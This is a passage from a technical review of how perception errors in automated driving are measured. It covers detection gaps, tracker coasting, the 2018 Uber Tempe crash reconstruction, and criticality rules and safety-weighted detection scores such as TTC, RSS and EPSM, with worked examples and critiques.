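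Salay and colleagues say that the assumption suits typical cars but not unusual ones. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too. If the detector missed one car in a thousand in every frame, the true figure would be ten times higher. If all of its misses fell on 5% of the cars, with the same detection rate, the figure would be about 500 times higher. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* adopts the limits of nine and five misses, but its safety case uses the share of single frames with a dangerous miss, 23%, and assumes that each such miss causes a crash. This is very cautious about isolated misses, but it does not measure how long misses last.

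In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a continuous-time version of the Markov chain to design an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They prove that, under a certain condition, the average squared deviation from the desired state stays bounded despite missed detections and noise.

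In a simplified case where the deviation grows exponentially at rate g during a gap, their condition can hold only if the mean gap is shorter than 1/(2g). This is true however rare gaps are, because a few very long gaps dominate the average. If the deviation doubles every second, the limit is 0.72 seconds, and a detector whose gaps average one second fails the condition even at a detection rate of 99.9%. Deviations grow more slowly in ordinary car-following, so the limit is longer. The method also requires the engineer to know the chain's transition rates, and a bounded average does not rule out a collision on a particular drive.

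### Gap length in a driving simulator

Piazzoni and colleagues tested how gaps affect a complete planner. They connected Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, to the LGSVL driving simulator. They bypassed Apollo's sensors and perception software and gave the planner the simulator's true list of objects, to which they added errors they had chosen. Because the errors were partly random, they ran every test at least 30 times.

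In the first group of tests, the car drives along a straight road, catches up with another vehicle and follows it to a red light. The other vehicle averages 7, 10 or 15 m/s. A two-state Markov chain determines when this vehicle disappears from the planner's list. The researchers varied the chain's long-run detection probability from 0 to 1 and its mean time in one state up to 10 seconds.

The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection frequency until the car detected the vehicle about 75% of the time, after which more frequent detection made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection frequency.

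The 75% applies to one version of Apollo on one kind of road, so it is not a target for detectors in general. The researchers also invented the gaps instead of measuring them on a real detector, so their results show which gaps this planner could handle, but not how often such gaps occur. This hardly affects the comparison between frequency and length, because inventing the gaps let them vary the two separately, which is impossible with a real detector.

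They also tested errors in the position of a pedestrian who either stood in the road or walked across it. They added random errors to the pedestrian's distance and direction, with standard deviations of up to 12% and 1.5 degrees respectively. The size of the errors made little difference to safety in either case. With the standing pedestrian, Apollo failed even when its information was perfect, which points to a weakness in the planner that better detection would not fix.

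### How a tracker bridges a gap

A tracker predicts where each known object will be in the next frame, usually by assuming constant speed and direction. It then matches the new detections to these predictions and corrects the position and speed of each matched object. If an object has no matching detection, the tracker can keep reporting the predicted position, which engineers call coasting, but it drops the object after a set time.

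Coasting works only while the prediction is accurate. If a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s stops as a gap begins, the predicted position is 1.4 m wrong after one second, more than twice the width of a typical pedestrian's box. A tracker that coasts for longer bridges more gaps, but it also makes the car brake for people who are no longer there.

Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, measured how long a gap in detection trackers can bridge. They used recordings from a mobile robot among pedestrians on a university campus, and gave the same lidar detections to six open-source trackers and one of their own. They looked at gaps that followed at least half a second of continuous detection. A tracker passed if it reported the person under the same identity, at roughly the right place, throughout the gap.

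After one second, the open-source tracker SimpleTrack was still correct in 45.4% of gaps and the researchers' own tracker in 37.0%. The other five trackers were correct in less than 1%. When the researchers gave their tracker the pedestrians' true identities and movements, it was correct in 86.8% of gaps, so most of its failures came from poor predictions and mistaken matches.

Settings explain part of the difference between trackers. The researchers' own tracker coasts for between 0.5 and 2 seconds, and for longer if its recent predictions for that person were accurate. The researchers tuned all the trackers for the best overall tracking score. These scores ranged only from 24% to 30% and barely reflected the differences in coasting. On a small computer of the kind robots carry, SimpleTrack processed a median of 2.2 frames per second, while lidar commonly delivers ten.

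The tracker Fast-Poly was much better at recognising a person after a gap in detections than at following them through it. It reported a valid position throughout only about 0.2% of half-second gaps, but when detections returned, it gave the person the same identity as before in 78.9% of cases. The planner has no person to avoid while the position is missing, but once the identity is restored, it can use the person's earlier motion.

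### Detected in every frame but without a speed

A planner needs an object's position and speed to predict where it is going, but a detection gives only the position. The tracker calculates the speed from the object's successive positions. Two positions a tenth of a second apart are not enough, because if each has a random error of 0.3 m, the calculated speed has an error of about 4.2 m/s, three times walking pace. With positions one second apart, the error falls to 0.4 m/s. If the tracker fails to link successive detections to the same object, it has to start estimating the speed again.

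Piazzoni and colleagues tested this with the pedestrian who walks across the road. The planner received a perfect detection in every frame, for a detection rate of 100%, but with a certain probability the system treated the detection as a new object. Safety fell as this probability rose. Near 0.5, when a track lasts two frames on average, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that the paths would cross, and did not brake. Frequent short interruptions had been easier to handle than rare long ones in the car-following tests, where the other vehicle was always in the car's path, so its position alone was enough reason to brake.

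The researchers designed this test after a real crash, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry road with street lighting. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the system had interpreted her as she crossed.

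| Seconds before impact | Reported class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
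| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. An object of class "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

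The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only for someone it continually detected and classified as a pedestrian, so a brief correct classification would not have helped.

The car initially had enough room to stop. It was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and it needed about 42 m to stop within the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. The system identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, when braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The human operator, whose job was to intervene in emergencies, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

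If a wrong class counts as a miss, the detection rate for this encounter is 0%. If any reported object counts as a detection, the rate is close to 100% from 5.6 seconds before impact. The system kept losing the woman's direction of movement, which neither figure measures. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes.

### Time to first detection

The first gap in an encounter is the time before the detector finds the object. In the two-state model, a new object that starts undetected stays undetected for an average of 1.1 frames with the first of the two 90% detectors and ten frames with the second. The second detector still misses 12% of these objects 20 frames, or two seconds, after the first frame. The simulated car that met a crossing cyclist in the CarlaNCAP tests failed this way, first detecting the cyclist 1.5 seconds too late.

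*Neuromorphic Object Detection* (2026) points out that mean average precision, the usual benchmark score, counts early and late detections equally, and suggests also reporting the time to first detection. The survey covers event cameras, whose pixels report changes in brightness within microseconds, and it measures this time from when the object first triggers such a change. Tests with ordinary cameras need another starting point, such as when the object comes into view.

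Many trackers wait for several detections before they report an object, to filter out false alarms, so a first detection does not immediately give the planner a usable track. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados counted a track as established once it began a full second of correct, uninterrupted output. Half a second after the first detection, the seven trackers they tested had established between 39% and 56% of tracks. After 0.2 seconds, Fast-Poly had established 45.0% and the researchers' own tracker 29.4%, but a slightly smaller share of the objects Fast-Poly reported were real.

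A detector can also miss a pedestrian it has already detected. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with a real pedestrian in front of a test car. The detector first found the pedestrian at a time-to-collision of 2.5 seconds, then missed them at about 2.25 seconds. At that moment, the apparent motion of the pixels in the pedestrian's box changed abruptly, which may mean that something briefly blocked the view. The researchers had not tried to build the best possible detector, so the example doesn't show how common such misses are.

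*Following the Flow* (2026), on finding small objects with event cameras, reports the longest run of consecutive misses for each object and the average length of its unbroken stretches of detection. Measuring gaps in detection requires closely spaced labels. In nuScenes, where labels are half a second apart, a gap of 0.4 seconds can fall entirely between two labels and leave the detection rate at 100%.

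## Which objects a detector must not miss

How much a gap in detection matters depends on the object. A car that misses the vehicle in front for two seconds may crash into it, but missing one on the far side of a motorway barrier for just as long has no effect on safety. The detection rate counts both gaps as the same number of missed object-frames.

*Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) calls an object critical if the car needs to perceive it to avoid a dangerous situation. Some researchers calculate a detection rate for critical objects only, while others include all objects but give the critical ones more weight. Both approaches need a rule that identifies critical objects from recorded positions and speeds.

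### Time, braking distance and safe distance

The most widely used rule is based on time-to-collision (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972. For two vehicles in the same lane,

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂)

where d is the gap between them, v₁ is the speed of the vehicle behind and v₂ is the speed of the vehicle in front. For vehicles heading towards each other, the speeds are added. An object is critical if the TTC is below a threshold, and published thresholds range from 1 to 4 seconds.

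The standard counterexample is a car that follows another closely at the same speed. Suppose both travel at 50 km/h, 5 m apart. The TTC is then infinite, so the car in front is not critical at any threshold. But if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the car behind brakes equally hard one second later, they collide almost immediately, with a speed difference of 29 km/h. The car behind therefore has to detect the one in front even while the gap is constant.

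Another rule treats an object as critical if it is closer than the distance the car needs to stop. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues calculate this distance for a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road. They get 22 m, which includes the distance travelled during 0.4 seconds of processing, a small safety margin and the car's length from rear axle to front bumper. The rule counts the car 5 m ahead at equal speed as critical. It is too lenient for oncoming traffic, because an oncoming vehicle also closes part of the gap.

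Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes the movement of both vehicles into account. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it as a set of mathematical driving rules. A car that follows them should never cause an accident, although others may still crash into it. One rule sets a minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction. It assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating:

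d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at least as hard as b_min, and the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

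Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values to be settled with regulators. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, suggests a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking at 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the minimum distance is

13.9 + 1.75 + 37.8 − 12.1 = 41.4 m

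so a car 5 m ahead is clearly critical. The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If the rear car keeps its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, the distance falls to 26 m, close to the 25 m that German drivers customarily keep at this speed. With a response time of 2 seconds and the original acceleration, it rises to 77 m.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show that the state of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the weather complicate the calculation further. Assuming the worst case for all of them can severely restrict how a car drives, and in some situations safety still cannot be guaranteed. On ice, for example, a rear car that can brake at only 1 m/s² needs 151 m for braking alone.

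The formula also fails in one case, which *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* addresses. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but a rear car that brakes harder than the front car can hit it before either has stopped. Suppose the front car is moving at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², while the rear car is moving at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² after one second at constant speed. Each needs 25 m to brake, so the formula gives a minimum distance of 20 m. After one second, the gap has shrunk to 9 m and the rear car is 12 m/s faster. The rear car would close another 12 m before slowing to the front car's speed, so they collide. Intel's values avoid this case because the front car's assumed braking is harder than the rear car's.

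RSS also has formulas for oncoming vehicles and for the distance to the side. Gamerdinger and colleagues see an advantage in these distances needing no threshold. But the assumed response time, acceleration and braking have the same effect as a threshold, since changing them changes which objects are critical.

### Testing the rules on simulated crashes

Gamerdinger and colleagues compared the rules on DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated traffic. They used 159 scenarios (4,995 frames) in which two vehicles collide. In each frame, they checked whether each rule classified the other vehicle as critical, using its true position and speed so that detection errors had no influence.

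The comparison also included time-to-accident, a formula from research on traffic conflicts, and SACRED, a set of minimum distances for motorways. The researchers combined SACRED with a related formula for crossing traffic.

| Rule | Crashes in which the other vehicle was critical in at least one frame | Frames in which it was critical | Mean time from first such frame to crash |
|---|---|---|---|
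| TTC below 1 s | 97.7% | 17.1% | 1.1 s |
| TTC below 4 s | 97.7% | 34.6% | 2.6 s |
| Braking distance plus 10% | 95.3% | 58.3% | 4.0 s |
| RSS, 1 m side margin | 89.5% | 18.8% | 1.7 s |
| RSS, applied from both vehicles | 97.7% | 37.5% | 2.4 s |
| Time-to-accident below 1.5 s | 100% | 97.6% | 5.7 s |
| SACRED | 100% | 97.9% | 5.7 s |

When RSS is applied from both vehicles, the other vehicle is also critical if the rule, applied from its position, makes the first car critical. This doubled the share of frames. The researchers also combined rules, counting a vehicle as critical if it was critical under either one. Time-to-accident and SACRED together reached 100% of frames.

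Gamerdinger and colleagues' test could not support their conclusion that time-to-accident and SACRED were among the most accurate rules, because it checked only the vehicle that was about to crash. A rule that classified every object as critical would have scored 100% in both columns. The formula they give for time-to-accident contains speeds but no distance, so it gives the same result for a car 5 m away and one 500 m away at the same speed.

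The same group (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) later corrected this in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*. They labelled every road user in a larger part of DeepAccident as critical or not, which gave 5.46 million labels, and now call the near-100% results of time-to-accident and SACRED unreliable. In the table below, precision is the share of objects classified as critical that are labelled critical, and recall is the share of objects labelled critical that the rule classified as critical.

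| Rule | All road users: precision | All road users: recall | Pedestrians: precision | Pedestrians: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 99.4% | 8.2% | 99.3% | 2.9% |
| RSS | 69.9% | 23.8% | 61.4% | 28.2% |
| Time-to-accident | 7.7% | 97.2% | 9.0% | 97.3% |
| SACRED | 7.8% | 80.4% | 9.0% | 80.2% |
| New rule for pedestrians | – | – | 95.9% | 44.9% |
| Random forest | 93.0% | 94.2% | – | – |

About 12 of every 13 objects that time-to-accident classified as critical were not critical. Time-to-collision (TTC) made almost no such errors but found only 3% of the critical pedestrians, because it assumes that people keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction.

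The new rule allows for a pedestrian who suddenly changes direction. A pedestrian is critical if the area they could reach within the prediction time, walking fast at 2.8 m/s, overlaps the area the car could reach. Anyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance is also critical. The rule still misses more than half of the pedestrians labelled critical.

The labels are uncertain because there is no standard definition of a critical object. The researchers created them partly by combining TTC, RSS and a third rule, and partly by calculating which objects could reach the car's path. TTC's high precision is probably due in part to its use in creating the labels. The new pedestrian rule and the labels also calculate the car's reachable area in the same way.

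The random forest, a standard machine-learning method, learned to reproduce the labels, so its high scores are not evidence that the labels are right. The researchers also chose its decision threshold on the test data, which favours it. Its inputs include the number of lidar points on each object, which measures how visible the object is rather than how dangerous it is.

### Scores that depend on the worst miss

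Once a rule has identified the critical objects, a score can penalise a detector for missing them. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2020) calculates such a score in several steps.

The starting point is an ordinary quality score between 0 and 1. For detection, it is the average of two numbers: 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses plus false alarms) to real objects, and the mean overlap of the matched boxes. Boxes near the car must fit more closely than distant ones. If the system includes a tracker, a similar score for tracking is added.

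They then predict where every object and the car will be over the time the car needs to brake to a stop, plus 10%. A missed object is critical if it comes closer than the RSS distance during this time. Vehicles waiting at a red light are included, because a driver might ignore the light. For each critical miss, the researchers estimate the impact speed and assign a factor that also depends on whether the car would hit a vehicle or an unprotected person:

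| Expected result of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Risk of minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Risk of serious injuries | 0.5 |
| High probability of death | 0 |

The quality score is multiplied by the lowest factor in the frame. A final factor reduces the score if the system is slow to detect objects after they become critical. This factor reaches zero when the delay is as long as the braking time.

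Volk and colleagues demonstrate the score on a street scene from the KITTI dataset, in which they increased the recorded speeds so that a collision would follow. The detector finds 5 of 9 objects and reports no false alarms, for a detection rate of 56% and a precision of 100%. Two of the four missed objects are critical, and one of them is a cyclist whom the car would probably kill. The factor is therefore 0, and so is the safety score, just as it would be if the detector had missed all nine objects.

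The safety score can also be much higher than the detection rate. On a simulated country road, the detector RRC had a detection rate of 14% and a safety score of 0.79. The scene contained only two other road users, one of them too far away to matter. On a simulated motorway, RRC found 4% of objects and the detector YOLOv3 found 23%, but RRC had the higher safety score, at 0.19 against 0.14. Volk and colleagues explain that RRC found more of the objects that could have led to a collision.

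Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, developed a simpler successor. They dropped the tracking score and the time factor because these largely measured the same things as the other parts. They also replaced RSS, which had performed poorly in the group's comparison of rules. EPSM gives each object a criticality c between 0 and 1. For vehicles, c depends on the TTC, the time and distance of the closest approach, and the danger of a collision from behind. The TTC part is

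c = 1 / (1 + e^(3·(TTC − 2.5)))

which is about 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds, so there is no sharp threshold. Severity is a second number between 0 and 1, which the researchers calculate from statistical models of injuries in real accidents. The weight w of a missed object is its criticality times its severity. The object score is

S = 1 − (16·w₀ + 4·w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / (16·c₀ + 4·c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

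The worst miss counts sixteen times and the second-worst four times. Detected objects add nothing to the numerator. If three objects each have a criticality of 1 and the detector misses one with a severity of 0.9, the detection rate is 67% but the score is 1 − 14.4/21, or 0.31.

In one DeepAccident scenario, the car approaches a junction and never detects a vehicle coming from the left, which then hits it. Over the 28 frames shown, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because it counts the missed vehicle as one miss in each frame, no matter how close it is.

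Across all 159 crash scenarios, the mean detection rate was 95%, while the mean object score was 0.70 and the lowest was 0.02. The detections came from a statistical sensor model that the researchers designed to produce dangerous misses, so the results show how the score responds to such misses, but not how often real detectors make them. Gamerdinger and colleagues add that the score, which they combine with one for lane detection, cannot guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

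### A detection rate weighted by danger

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, stay closer to the ordinary detection rate. They count each object by its weight instead of as 1. The weight combines three values: the object's current distance from the car, the distance at which it will pass if both keep their speed and direction, and the time until then. Each value x is converted into a number between 0 and 1:

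κ(x) = max(0, 1 − x² / Z²)

Z is the limit beyond which the value no longer matters. Engineers choose one limit for the current distance, one for the passing distance and one for the time. The object's total weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance) · (1 − κ_passing) · (1 − κ_time)

so one high value is enough for a high weight. The safety-weighted recall is then

R = (sum of estimated weights of detected objects) / (sum of true weights of all real objects)

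The estimated weights use the positions and speeds reported by the detector. Ceccarelli and Montecchi cap the result at 1.

Suppose the limits are 30 m, 20 m and 8 seconds. An oncoming car 15 m away that will pass at a distance of 2 m in one second has a weight of almost exactly 1. A car 28 m away that is driving away has a weight of 0.13. A detector that finds only one of the two has an ordinary detection rate of 50%. Its weighted rate is 89% if it finds the oncoming car and 11% if it finds the one driving away, assuming it estimates their positions and speeds correctly.

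Using estimated weights in the numerator can let an overestimate for one object offset a miss of another. For example, if two objects each have a true weight of 0.5, and the detector misses one but overestimates the speed of the other so that its estimated weight is 1, the weighted rate is 100%.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi applied their weights to nine detectors on the nuScenes validation scenes, counting only cars. They tried 1,500 combinations of limits and ranked the detectors by a weighted version of average precision. The ranking differed from the ordinary one in 1,425 combinations when a match required the box centres to be within 4 m of each other, and in 567 when they had to be within 0.5 m. The table shows the results for a match distance of 2 m and limits of 10 m, 35 m and 8 seconds, one of the combinations that changed the ranking most.

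| Detector | Average precision | Rank | Weighted average precision | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REG1.6 | 0.874 | 1 | 0.8837 | 4 |
| SSNREG | 0.872 | 2 | 0.8912 | 1 |
| REG400 | 0.870 | 3 | 0.8839 | 2 |
| REGSEC | 0.863 | 4 | 0.8838 | 3 |
| SSN | 0.860 | 5 | 0.8691 | 6 |
| FPN | 0.857 | 6 | 0.8748 | 5 |
| SEC | 0.833 | 7 | 0.8611 | 7 |
| PGD | 0.703 | 8 | 0.7382 | 8 |
| FCOS | 0.655 | 9 | 0.7061 | 9 |

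REG1.6 drops from first to fourth, but only 0.0002 separates it from second place. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. The two camera-based detectors, PGD and FCOS, stay far behind the seven that use lidar. The result shows that the weights can affect the choice between similar detectors, but not that ordinary rankings are badly wrong.

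In *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues identified dangerous misses by calculating the worst-case time to collision (TTC) for pedestrians, allowing for uncertainty in how people will move. Two networks with similar ordinary performance differed significantly in the number of critical scenarios found this way.

### How hard the car would have to brake

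A weight between 0 and 1 has no physical meaning. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead measure how much braking or steering an error would require. For a missed object moving at constant speed, the necessary deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2·(R − Δv·t))

where Δv is the speed at which the car is closing in, R is the distance and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stationary one at 50 km/h from 40 m away, this gives 2.7 m/s² at the start. After two seconds without a detection, it gives 12 m/s², more than a car can achieve, and the researchers record such values as 10. The highest value during a miss is its maximum deceleration rate.

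For false alarms, the method multiplies the average braking an alarm would cause by its duration to get the speed the car would lose. One phantom object about 20 m ahead lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. The method also calculates the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object. In one case, the detector missed the vehicle ahead for 38 frames and the braking value reached 10, but a gentle lane change at 0.5 m/s² would have been enough to avoid it. The calculation does not check whether the next lane was free.

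Kaul and colleagues tested three combinations of detector and tracker on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error (4 m/s² for misses). On nuScenes, BEVFusion missed the most cars and had the most critical misses, 919, compared with 696 for AB3DMOT. But its false alarms for cars would have caused less than a tenth as much unnecessary braking. All systems used the same confidence threshold, so part of the difference may come from how each one assigns confidence scores.

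The researchers argue that their measure identifies dangers that time to collision (TTC) does not. Of 3,237 misses that would have required braking at more than 3 m/s², 32% had a TTC above 4 seconds. But about 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were not in the ego vehicle's path, and their median distance to the side was more than 20 m. They were counted because the step that selects which objects could collide with the ego vehicle does not account for lanes or barriers. It allows every vehicle to accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² for up to five seconds, which could take it up to about 26 m to either side of its path.

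The number of misses with a critical braking value fell from 2,946 to 47 under a stricter collision check that predicts a single path for each vehicle. The choice of collision check therefore mattered more than the braking formula. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the counts as upper bounds. They recommend using the measures to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify a vehicle.

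### What weighting costs

A weighted score is no longer the frequency of an event. Volk and colleagues state that their score is not a percentage, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi state that their weights are not probabilities. Weighted recall is, at best, the chance of detecting an object drawn at random in proportion to its weight, but cars do not meet objects in those proportions. If each weight were the probability that missing the object leads to a crash, one could calculate expected collisions, but nobody estimated these weights that way. The binomial confidence interval for a detection rate also does not apply to weighted scores.

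Volk and colleagues divide their score into five levels, from "insufficient" to "excellent", to make it easier to interpret. They call a score of 0.5 "good". EPSM uses the same ranges but calls 0.5 "bad", although the description, "low probability of minor injuries", is the same in both.

The scores also depend on limits that someone has to choose. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say this is intentional, because a car on an empty motorway and a car in a city need different detectors. They propose that engineers derive the limits from the intended use and then choose the detector that scores best. This is reasonable if the engineers fix the limits before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer could search the 1,500 available combinations for one that favours its own detector. Other scores avoid hand-set weights by comparing what the planner does with and without the detection error.

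The most serious problem is a miss that gets too little weight. When two cars have exactly the same velocity, Ceccarelli and Montecchi set the values for passing distance and time to zero, so only the current distance counts. With the 10 m limit used in the table of nine detectors, a car whose centre is 10 m ahead, which leaves a gap of about 5.5 m, then has a weight of 0, so a detector can miss it in every frame without losing any score. The weight is also 0 if the car ahead is pulling away at 0.1 m/s, but jumps to 1 if the gap is closing at 0.1 m/s. Cars in a line of traffic constantly switch between slightly closing and slightly opening gaps, although Ceccarelli and Montecchi call equal velocities a rare case.

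Pedestrians pose a similar problem in EPSM. A pedestrian has the maximum criticality of 1 within a circle whose radius is the distance they would cover in four seconds. That is 5 to 6 m for someone walking, but zero for someone standing at the kerb. The group's 2026 rule fixes this by using a fast walking speed for every pedestrian.

The detection rate remains a frequency if only critical objects are counted and each counts equally. Feifel and colleagues do this for CityPersons, a set of street images with labelled pedestrians. They use the 22 m stopping distance to define a foreground group of 348 clearly visible pedestrians, and calculate the miss rate for that group. They trained four network designs eleven times each and averaged the miss rates over a range of confidence thresholds. The best design on the usual benchmark was also the best in the foreground, with a miss rate of 3.8%. The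 worst on the benchmark, with 11.6%, came second in the foreground, with 4.5%, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

Feifel and colleagues propose choosing the confidence threshold so that the detector misses as few foreground pedestrians as possible, ideally none. They write that having no misses would ensure the correct detection of every such pedestrian, but this holds only for the images tested. By the rule of three, a detector that misses none of 348 pedestrians could still have a miss probability of up to 0.9%, even if the pedestrians are independent samples and the engineers chose the threshold on other images.

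At 50 km/h, the same calculation gives a stopping distance of 45 m instead of 22 m, so many pedestrians in the background group would become critical. The foreground group also excludes people who are largely hidden, however close they are. Feifel and colleagues put these 932 pedestrians in separate groups, one of which would include a person stepping out from behind a parked van.

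## Detection rates in critical scenarios

A critical scenario is a traffic situation in which a perception error could lead to a collision, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked van. Researchers report two different rates for such scenarios and call both detection rate or recall. The critical detection rate is the share of objects in critical scenarios that the detector finds. The recognition rate is the share of critical scenarios that a system flags as critical. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, software that flags every case of hard braking may recognise most critical scenarios without detecting any pedestrians, and a detector can find every pedestrian without indicating which one the car is about to hit.

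### How the overall rate hides the critical rate

Suppose a test contains 10,000 objects, 100 of them in critical scenarios.

| | Objects | Detected | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenarios | 9,900 | 9,880 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Critical scenarios | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,940 | 60 | 99.4% |

Two thirds of the misses fall on 1% of the objects. The overall rate is an average, weighted by the share w of objects that are in critical scenarios:

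overall rate = (1 − w) · ordinary rate + w · critical rate

With w at 1%, raising the critical rate from 60% to 80% increases the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points. An engineer who knows only the overall rate and w can therefore infer little about the critical rate. It would be 40% if all 60 misses were in critical scenarios, and 100% if none were.

The critical rate is also much less certain, because it is based on 100 objects. Its exact 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, while the interval for the overall rate runs from 99.2% to 99.5%. Measuring the critical rate to within two percentage points would take about 2,300 critical objects, and a test with the same share of critical objects would need 230,000 objects to include that many.

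*Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) proposes separate detection rates for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision and for objects that could collide with the car. The ordinary rate is still somewhat informative about safety. In simulated crashes, Gamerdinger and colleagues found that their safety score and the ordinary measures mostly rose and fell together, except when the detector missed a highly critical object.

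The overall rate also changes with the mix, as in the earlier example of adults and children. In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) makes a similar point about accidents. Popov divides driving into operating conditions, each with its own accident probability per mile, and updates both these probabilities and the share of miles in each condition as the car drives. In one invented example, the most dangerous of five conditions should make up 10% of the miles. A car then drives 100 miles without an accident, 45 of them in that condition. With Popov's starting values, its expected accident probability rises from 0.23% to 0.30% per mile, even though the estimate for each condition has fallen.

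### Why critical data are scarce

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driverless-car company Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare and difficult scenarios, such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and pedestrians crossing in poor visibility. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of these, leaving about 0.03% of the original driving. Not all of the remaining driving was dangerous, so critical scenarios in the strict sense may be rarer still.

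Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the scarcity of critical scenarios is a root cause of why automated vehicles are hard to make safe. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles. In most research on recognising rare classes of image, the common classes are about 100 times as frequent as the rare ones. For critical scenarios, the ratio can be a million.

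Scarcity also makes training harder. A network learns in small steps, and the software estimates the direction of each step by averaging over many examples. If only one example in a million carries useful information, the rest add noise. Liu and Feng show that, under a simplifying assumption, the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times what it would be if the software ignored the uninformative examples. They add that the network has to learn from near misses as well as crashes.

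In *VLM-AutoDrive*, Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained models that process video and text to sort dashcam clips into normal driving, near-collisions and collisions. Only 1,000 of their 53,000 clips showed collisions, and a model trained on this imbalanced mix had an F1 score of zero for collisions. When the researchers repeated the collision clips 15 times and the near-collision clips twice, the score rose to 0.64.

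In testing, scarcity increases the number of samples needed. To estimate a probability p with a relative standard error ε, plain random sampling needs about

n = (1 − p) / (p · ε²)

samples. For an event with a probability of one in 1,000 and an error of 1%, *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives a figure of 10 million.

### Simulated and staged scenarios

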